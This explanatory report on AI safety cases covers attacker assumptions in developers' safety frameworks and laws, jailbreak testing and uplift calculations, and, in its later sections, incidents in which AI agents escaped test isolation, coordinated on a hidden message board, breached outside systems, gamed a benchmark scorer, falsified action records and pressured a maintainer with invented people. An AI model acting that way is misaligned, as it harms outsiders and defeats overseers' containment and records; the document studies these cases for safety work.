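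| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), with the May 2026 framework | "External and internal adversaries", with no resources given | Novices, experts and small organisations | Yes, as "a misaligned model" | Nobody expressly |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Whoever RAND's levels 2 to 4 are meant to stop | People with low to medium resources, for weapons | Yes, if it resists direction or shutdown | Insiders at level 2, through RAND's definition |
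| Meta, February 2025, with the April 2026 successor | Silent in 2025; protection as far as practicable | People of low, moderate or high skill, depending on the weapon | Not in 2025; loss of control added in 2026 | Silent in 2025 |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | People who ask for restricted help | Partly, through tests of honesty | States, by implication |

Readers can't use the table to rank developers' safety-consciousness by the length of their attacker lists. "External and internal adversaries" covers more people than "a motivated non-state actor", but the second claim is easier to test, because a break-in by an ordinary criminal gang would disprove it.

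### The December 2025 comparison

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the 2024 summit in Seoul. It rates each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports every score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

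Threat modelling comes under risk identification, where the median score was 16% and the best practices combined would have scored 47%. Risk identification also includes listing known risks and searching for unknown ones, so the 16% doesn't measure threat modelling alone. Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks. They tended to start from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This can make them overlook attackers as well as risks, because a company that starts with weapons will think of terrorists but may never consider a fraudster or a jealous ex-partner.

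The results on risk tolerance matter more to someone writing a safety case. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to set a danger threshold for the AI model and an effectiveness threshold that safeguards must meet once the model reaches it, and to use a risk model to explain why those safeguards would be enough.

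The second threshold should specify an attacker. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can help novices make a weapon, its filter will stop 99% of harmful requests. As with the office agent and the forged receipts, nobody can check that promise until the developer specifies who is making the requests.

Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, with most companies describing open research instead of safeguards. This fits the exploratory tiers in OpenAI's later framework. A company can therefore say that its model is a possible attacker and still have little evidence that it could stop an attack by the model.

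The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a framework could gain credit for naming an attacker who is much too weak. A written commitment may also differ from what the company does. Siméon Campos co-wrote both the comparison and the earlier proposal that its benchmark came from, so companies that organise their work differently from that proposal may have lost marks. Low scores may also be natural in a field this young. The comparison predates Anthropic's third version and OpenAI's second framework, so its scores don't assess either.

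Companies have sometimes weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification, and this finding still holds. A safety case that cites a framework should therefore keep a copy of the version it used, because the next version may assume a weaker attacker.

### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "adequate". Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security comes closer than any other rule discussed here to requiring a threat model.

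Developers who sign that chapter have to set a security goal that specifies which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects. In setting the goal, they have to consider what their models can do now and what they are likely to do later. More capable models attract more skilled thieves, so the goal may need to change as the models improve.

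The Code's minimum list of attackers does not include states. A developer must consider them only if it expects them to attack, so it could conveniently predict that they won't. That prediction would be hard to defend, however, for a company whose models find unknown security flaws without human help. The Code also counts the model among possible insiders, since it mentions models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage. This may explain why OpenAI lists a sandbox under insider threats.

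For misuse, the Code calls for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, but it doesn't specify how much pressure or from whom. When a risk involves people who might misuse the model, evaluators must match those people's realistic abilities. A developer therefore has to form a view of those people, even if the public never sees it.

The public version may well be less detailed than the one the regulator gets. OpenAI describes its newer framework as the publicly available summary of its framework under the Code. The summary names insiders but no outside thief, so a customer can't rely on it for a claim about theft. OpenAI may still be complying with the Code, because the full document may contain the security goal. The customer could ask OpenAI for that goal, or at least for the kinds of attacker it names.

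The Code binds only companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can propose another way of showing that its security is adequate. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from being changed or taken by "internal or external parties". Because that phrase covers everyone, developers have to consider insiders, which is useful, but they don't have to distinguish a careless contractor from a foreign intelligence service.

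The law is stricter about what developers can assume about the model itself. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. A developer therefore can't comply by treating the model only as a tool that might malfunction, but the developer can still choose how capable to assume the model is.

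SB 53 also leaves out some attackers through its definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a model to plan a billion-dollar attack but personally directed each step might fall outside that part of the definition. The cyber category in OpenAI's newer framework is broader, covering help to malicious people as well as attacks by the model alone. A developer whose safety case claims only to meet the Californian definition should note this gap.

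New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. The bill that the legislature first passed required protection against misuse and unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors". This wording did not amount to a threat model, but it would have made it hard for developers to justify planning only for amateurs. The amended law instead follows California's in having developers describe their practices. It is stricter than California's law in other respects, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

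A developer could comply with both state laws while describing the attacker only vaguely. It could list its encryption, access rules and staff checks, and say only that these protect against internal and external parties. This would be harder under the EU Code, which requires the developer to name kinds of attacker. But the developer could satisfy the Code's wording with "criminals, insiders and hostile states" and still give no budget, time or number of attempts. A reviewer would then be unable to say which break-in would disprove the developer's security claim.

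The penalties may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state's lawyers can check a promise to stop ten professionals for six months more easily than a promise of "robust" security. A company's own lawyers will therefore probably prefer the vaguer promise, whatever its security engineers think.

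Security is a better reason for developers to withhold some detail. Publishing the precise limit of their defences would show attackers how much effort they need, and a developer that admits it can't stop a state might lead one to attack. California's law lets companies redact published documents to protect security. Developers should publish the class of attacker they assume and give the regulator the rest. Anthropic's old list publicly named classes of attacker for more than a year, and RAND's classes are public, so naming one reveals very little about a company's defences.

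A security goal that a reviewer could use might look like this, for an invented developer:

- Claim: an attacker up to RAND's class OC3 is unlikely to obtain the weights of any model above our High threshold.
  - Context: ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or one insider with significant access. The attackers may use any AI model on the market.
  - Context: the model counts as an insider. It may try to copy its own weights or help somebody outside.
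  - Excluded: state operations of class OC4 or OC5, a risk that the board has accepted. Copying the model through its answers, which a separate claim covers.
  - Evidence: three break-in attempts a year by outside teams with these resources. The regulator receives the full reports.
  - Lapses: after six months, or earlier if a model reaches the Critical threshold or somebody steals weights from a comparable developer.

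This would fit on half a page of a published framework. It meets the EU Code's requirement for named actors more fully than a bare list does, and neither state law prevents a developer from publishing it. Excluding nation-state attackers would draw criticism, as Anthropic's exclusion did. But stating the exclusion would let a customer such as a defence ministry make an informed decision to run the model somewhere with stronger protection, which it couldn't do if the framework referred only to "adversaries".

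## Arguing that safeguards hold against deliberate misuse

Suppose a chatbot's maker checks a million ordinary conversations and finds a harmful answer in 20 of them. This is good evidence that people who use the chatbot normally will rarely get harmful answers. But it supports only an accident claim, because hardly any of the users in those conversations were trying to get a harmful answer.

A model's refusal to answer plainly worded dangerous questions is weak evidence that its safeguards hold against deliberate misuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls testing with such questions a safety evaluation. In a jailbreak evaluation, testers rework the same questions to get them past the safeguards. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 dangerous requests to four leading models, ten times each,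 without trying to get around the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well, each giving a harmful answer to only one of the 360. When the testers did try to get around the safeguards, they found more than 200 reliable ways past Gemini's and no reliable way past GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some published scores combine both kinds of test. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) merges four public evaluations with the company's own test of refusals under attack. A single number is convenient for choosing a model, but a safety case should cite the refusal test separately, since good results on the other four evaluations could hide a poor result on that test.

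A security claim about misuse has to specify who is attacking, how much effort that person would need to get past the safeguards, and how much harm would follow. For weaker models, Shah and colleagues describe a simpler argument that the model lacks the ability to help an attacker. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to base the argument on its safeguards.

### The example safety case, step by step

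*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Several of the authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that developers needed a way to decide how well safeguards must perform for a given level of risk. The argument's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. To set that threshold, the developer has to turn phrases in its framework such as "high risk" into a number.

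The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts as serious if it lasts more than two weeks. A separate claim, based on tests of what the model can do, is that the assistant can't push the risk above the threshold in any other way. If it could also help a trained team, the developer would have to repeat the argument for that team.

The developer then lists its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking identities, banning accounts, rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and making daily updates to block newly discovered ones.

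Skilled testers stand in for the novices. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of an attack, and keep it secret from the people who build the safeguards. Each tester tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they got answered after each hour of work. The developer can compare these hours with the time a novice is willing to spend, which a success rate alone doesn't allow.

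Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately. The testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time a second team needed to get a new account. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the second team couldn't try.

The next step turns hours into harm. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long novices persist (a distribution f(t)) and the chance of success after time t (p(t)). Then

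expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by slowing the novice down:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here p₁ is the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and p₂ is the chance with safeguards. The novice makes r requests at a rate of Q a week, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. Novices can still reach the same chance of success, but some will give up first.

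The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below the threshold, and testers keep attacking it after release. If their results suggest that the harm will rise above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the added harm took three months to cross the threshold.

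### The calculation with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Ten novices a year make a serious attempt, each gives up after 20 weeks of 40 hours, and a success causes £1 billion of damage. Without the assistant, each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, so an attempt has a 0.2% chance. The expected harm is

10 × 0.2% × £1 billion = £20 million a year.

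An unprotected assistant answers ten useful requests a week and makes each week's work five times as effective. The chance of success rises to 1% and the expected harm to £100 million.

With safeguards, the testers need an average of 12 hours to get each request answered. Ten requests therefore take an extra 120 hours, or three working weeks, so a week's work now takes four weeks. The chance of success falls to 0.25% and the expected harm to £25 million a year. The assistant accounts for £5 million of that harm, which is below the £10 million threshold, so the developer can release it.

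The table changes only the hours per request.

| Hours to get a request answered | Expected harm per year | Harm the assistant adds | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | £20 million | None | Yes |
| 12 | £25 million | £5 million | Yes |
| 6 | £40 million | £20 million | No |
| 3 | £57 million | £37 million | No |
| 0 | £100 million | £80 million | No |

If getting past the safeguards takes 16 hours, it takes as much time as the assistant saves, so safeguards can be effective without being unbreakable. But cutting that time from 12 hours to 6 quadruples the added harm, because that harm is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The assistant passes only if attackers actually need more than about nine hours and 20 minutes, so the argument depends heavily on how well the testers' times represent the attackers'.

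The average also doesn't show how the effort is spread across requests. Suppose a tester takes 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on practically any request, and every later request then succeeds immediately. The first success takes eight times as long as before, but the novice loses only two and a half of the 20 weeks and the assistant adds £67.5 million a year. A developer that reports only the time to the first jailbreak leaves out how long later requests take, which matters more.

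Clymer and colleagues rely on daily updates to block methods of getting past the safeguards. Their experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so an update should block a method before it has helped much. But the developer can block only the methods that its filters catch or somebody reports, so a novice who finds one that the filters miss, and tells nobody, could keep using it.

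Clymer and colleagues say the model makes six assumptions, "some of which are false", but they think developers can adjust all of them to err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. In the invented example, if the assistant encouraged another ten people a year to try, it would add £25 million, even if the safeguards worked exactly as tested. For several claims like this one, the only evidence in the safety case is "Expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the uplift part a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, as long as reviewers can see the inputs and change them.

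Reviewers should also check the baseline used to measure added harm. If another company's poorly protected model had already raised the expected harm from £20 million to £25 million, this developer's assistant would appear to add nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that attackers who meet a refusal will probably try other models, so a baseline that includes those models may be realistic. But if reviewers accept it, each developer could use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

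### Whether the testers resemble the attackers

The safety case claims that the testers are more competent on average than novices, have comparable resources and are well motivated. The developer hires them for their record of defeating safeguards, pays a bonus for success, and makes sure that they own no shares in the company. It drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. Testers can use anything a novice could, including other AI models and black markets. They can also start with the easiest requests, while a real novice needs particular answers, roughly in order. All of this should make the testers faster than real attackers, so the test would overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it.

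Outside testers sometimes have further advantages. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor users. If people with this much help need a long time to get past the safeguards, a novice will probably need longer.

The measurements are less reassuring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a protocol in which testers report their own development time. In the invented example, testers who rounded nine hours up to 12 would turn a fail into a pass, so a developer should check such reports against its logs. The protocol counts an answer as a success if it scores at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer, and a vulnerability as high-risk if it gets more than five of eight target questions answered. A method that got four answered would not count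 as high-risk, but those might be the four that a particular attacker needs.

Results also depend on who takes part. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people attacked a group of AI models, and 1,179 of them got past the safeguards at least once. A developer that picked five of those people at random would have about a 22% chance of getting nobody who had succeeded. Hiring on past results reduces this risk, but even a strong team is small compared with the number of people who can try after release.

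### When one success reaches everyone

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that people who mean no harm may find jailbreaks and share them. A novice can copy in minutes what took someone else weeks. In the invented example, the hours per request would fall to almost zero for all ten novices at once, and the added harm would rise to £80 million a year. If the quickest of the thousands who tried publishes the method, that person is the relevant attacker.

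*Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model also worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer can at least check whether old jailbreaks still work before release, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds.

The example safety case accounts for jailbreak sharing by letting testers search for and buy published jailbreaks, so a new one soon shows up in the estimate. The developer then has a month to respond. But the simulation includes a three-month delay because a novice still has months of work to do after the safeguards fail. The invented example has no such delay, because it treats every week of work as equally likely to bring success. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days. They leave such threats as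 an open problem.

An attacker may not need the months that the developer is counting on to carry out a cyberattack if the model does most of the work. According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks that the model carried out itself with software tools.

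The argument also fails if somebody steals the model's weights. The safety case's only claim about this is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. For a valuable model, that claim needs support from a separate security claim about theft.

### When testers find nothing

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated that an attacker with their tools could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on one leading model and $278 on another. They found no universal jailbreak on two other models, and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,200 to find one. They also warned that even meeting their Minimal Standard does not guarantee security.

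The standard is for developers to protect models against common attacks with defences that other companies already use. Failing it is strong evidence that safeguards are weak, but passing is much weaker evidence that they are strong, partly because the standard leaves out a class of more powerful attacks. The $14,200 figure is also less than half of what the novice in the example safety case might be able to spend, so even the best result in these tests wouldn't show that safeguards would stop that person.

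A finding of no universal jailbreaks also depends on the grader's accuracy. In a check against human reviewers, the automatic grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues counted a method as universal only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If the grader missed 24% throughout, a method that really worked on 95% of requests would have scored below the 75% threshold and gone uncounted. They acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they found, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That is a fair answer for ranking models, but a safety case has to show how strong one model's safeguards are.

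Timm and colleagues found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they tested, although the AI Security Institute had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6 before launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported, and because Timm and colleagues tested against common attacks while the institute's experts looked for new ones. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that attackers routinely devise new methods that work on new models.

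A developer can still use a failed search in the calculation, by assuming that a universal jailbreak would have turned up just after the testers stopped. Suppose that each tester in the invented example searched for 200 hours and found nothing. A novice who succeeded at that point would have 15 weeks left to use the assistant freely, and the assistant would add £55 million a year. Each tester would have to search for 560 hours without success for this evidence alone to bring the figure below the threshold. Otherwise the developer has to show that it would notice and block the jailbreak in time.

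### Results on newer models

Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. Even at 1.4%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may not be a universal jailbreak, and the attacker might be banned before the fiftieth attempt, so a safety case that cites these rates also needs evidence about bans.

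OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% figure seems low given that Timm and colleagues failed to find any universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. One likely reason is that OpenAI was measuring the model's own refusals, while Timm and colleagues also had to get past the filters around it.

A safety case that counts a model's own refusals and its filters as two layers of protection should include tests of each with the other switched off. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one biology test when OpenAI had switched off the filters. With all the safeguards on, every version refused every request, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed how rarely the early version refused on its own. After SecureBio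 reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

Safeguards can also change after launch without announcement. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month and found that most were stable. But in early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57%. The line between what the model answered and what it refused had moved, and a reviewer who relied on the launch results wouldn't have known. This doesn't show that the model had become easier to misuse, and biologists may have welcomed the change.

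## Arguing safety when the AI system itself may act against its safeguards

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the harm and uses the model as a tool. But an AI agent can also bypass a safeguard without being asked to, because the safeguard is in the way of its task. Specialists disagree about whether that is an accident or an attack. A safety case writer has to choose, because each classification requires different evidence.

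### Accident or attack

On the accident view, misaligned behaviour looks like a product fault because neither the developer nor any outsider wants the harm. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, unintended harm is a matter of safety. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, likewise attributes break-ins by Anthropic's models to a "malfunction". The view also has a practical attraction, because engineers can fix a cause such as an impossible task or a wrong network setting, and they may find it sooner if they aren't looking for an adversary.

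The attack view starts from the model's behavior. A capable agent that meets a barrier can try something else, and can keep trying for days. It can do this without malice, just as someone can jailbreak a chatbot as a joke. The agent also resembles a hostile insider because it starts inside the company, with tools and access the developer gave it.

The best reason for the attack view is that a more capable model is more likely to find a gap in its sandbox, whereas a dough mixer's switch sticks equally often no matter who uses it. A claim about the sandbox can therefore become false when the model improves, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

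A team that treats an attack as an accident will count uneventful test runs as evidence of safety, when they may show only that earlier models didn't look for a way around the safeguards or couldn't find one. The team may discover its mistake when a model harms an outsider. If it instead treats an accident as an attack, it will build stronger barriers but leave the cause in place, so the next model gets the same impossible task. It will also slow its own research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes "a substantial safety overhead" from the controls OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Treating an attack as an accident is usually the worse mistake, because the harm falls on outsiders.

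### What "isolated" assumed

OpenAI introduced those controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it wrote that such tests run in "a highly isolated environment". There was one exception, an internal service from which the models could install software. Written out as a safety case, the claim might have looked like this:

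- Claim: a model under test can't reach systems outside the test environment.
  - Argument: the environment has no direct internet connection, and the software service passes on only what the tests need.
  - Assumptions: the service has no flaw that a model could find and use; each agent works alone; agents don't look for a way out; staff who see a warning sign will recognise it and stop the test.

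All four assumptions failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began in May to use the service to leave each other messages. Later that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic brought the service down, and investigators found that agents had compromised it. OpenAI took it offline, dealt with the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

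Agents were on the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The restart on 7 July shows the problem with thinking in terms of accidents. Replacing a broken part usually restores a safety claim, but closing a way out that agents have found isn't enough, because they can look for another. The claim then needs a new argument that covers their search for ways out as well as the one they found.

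OpenAI was asking the models to break into computers, so the models themselves were possible attackers. The claim that the test environment was isolated needed the label "both", because isolation has to withstand wrong settings as well as a model that looks for a way out. But unless somebody had tested the environment against models this capable, the accurate label was "accident". Seeing that word beside "isolated" might have made someone hesitate before running a hacking test there.

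### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

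The isolation claim becomes harder to support as the number of agents grows. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (these figures are invented), the chance that at least one would succeed is about 86%. If the agents can leave each other messages, one success may be enough to let them all out.

Much of what Wijk and colleagues found supports the accident view. The agents do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how ExploitGym was scored so that they could cheat, often because their own task was impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Leaving them out would probably have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

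Other findings fit the attack view better. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the permitted scope, but this rarely changed what they did, though one refused to take part. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the records. A false record would also mislead a safety team that relied on it, even though the agents weren't trying to fool the team.

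The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and didn't study how the behaviour arose in training. They also delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them. OpenAI's report drew on their findings, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

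OpenAI's report on the incident includes both security and alignment lessons. In the security lessons, OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour with coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors. In the alignment lessons, it calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

The second description is too reassuring. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI trains its models to persist, and agents had been leaving messages since May. Like the mixer's two switches under sabotage, these conditions were not independent, because an agent with an impossible task has a reason to keep going and to look for help.

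OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's released products. This is useful evidence for an accident claim about ordinary customers, but less useful for a claim about containment, because a few agents may be enough to start a breach. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and at Hugging Face hundreds of agents followed up a discovery that a single agent had made.

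### When the internet was already open

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasted these incidents, in which the models had internet access by mistake, with one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given its model access deliberately.

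| Tests | How the agents reached the internet | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They defeated the isolation. | A model under test can't get out. |
| Anthropic | An outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. | The environment has no internet connection. |
| AISI | The testers allowed it. | An agent with internet access will leave strangers alone. Nobody seems to have written this claim down. |

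In Anthropic's tests, the claim about the connection was false before any model acted. This was plainly an accident, and testers might well have caught it by trying to open an outside web page before each run. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned as well. The two problems it named were recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Researchers reran the models from points in the original records and changed what the models could see. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when it saw clearer signs that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company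 but assumed that the attack was allowed. When researchers added hints that it wasn't, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

A clear statement of what is off limits might therefore work well as a safeguard for one model but poorly for another, so a safety case can't rely on tests of "Claude" in general. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models behaved in similar ways in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

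Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. But one of its new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Tests of a monitor usually include a model that tries to deceive it. This result suggests that they should also include a model that is not trying to deceive the monitor but whose reasoning is wrong and convincing.

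AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had no barrier between its agents and the internet, because the agents needed to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

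Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked" other companies. Both words are fair, since the testers intended no attack and the agents chose their own targets. The causes were also mixed, because errors in the instructions led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

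AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now wants containment that doesn't depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to break out, so the incident provides little evidence that the sandbox would stop one that did.

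### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report by 卜, lists three layers of protection that the case must cover: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

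The review has several steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. A colleague writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
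5. If a new problem, such as a security weakness, could undercut the safety case, OpenAI must immediately begin pausing all the related runs.

The written dissent is the most promising of these. People writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, while a colleague assigned to attack the argument might have asked in June what would happen if the agents pooled their discoveries. The dissent also stays on file, so a later reviewer can check whether the team answered it or only acknowledged it.

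When each reviewer has a veto, a safety case has to convince the most sceptical one. The vetoes add less protection if the reviewers all depend on the same information. Three leaders who read the same mistaken monitoring report will probably all approve the run, much as one exploit can defeat two identical controllers. The reviewers also work for the same employer, which wants the run to go ahead. The guidelines partly address this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and making the run's senior leader directly responsible for it.

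The rule about unacknowledged alerts wouldn't have stopped the test in June, because staff responded to the alert and let the test continue. The August controls that eWeek describes are stricter, since they halt the flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under a security case, a developer should halt a run when a new weakness undercuts the argument. But OpenAI had also stopped and restarted in early July, so the conditions for restarting matter as much as the halt. A rule that lets the team resume once it has closed the gap treats the weakness as an isolated fault. The team should have to revise the safety case first, and someone should write a new dissent.

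The guidelines come close to treating the model as an attacker. They assume it may exploit badly designed training tasks, recognise when it is being tested and change its behaviour to suit. They require red teams to keep trying to break the containment, and they require records that nobody can alter, which is a sensible precaution after what happened in July.

The monitoring requirement is more optimistic, because it focuses on catching known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a monitor that a company expands after an incident should catch that incident. Evidence about the next incident has to come from testers who try behaviour that the monitor's designers haven't seen.

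### Anthropic's changed risk rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for hazards such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that its models had carried out during tests. Anthropic rates catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, separately.

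Anthropic was right to change the rating, and the change is also relevant to the dispute about labels. Purely operational failures would have been evidence about little more than network settings. By raising a rating that concerns the model's conduct, Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about the model too, before it had published its finding of misalignment.

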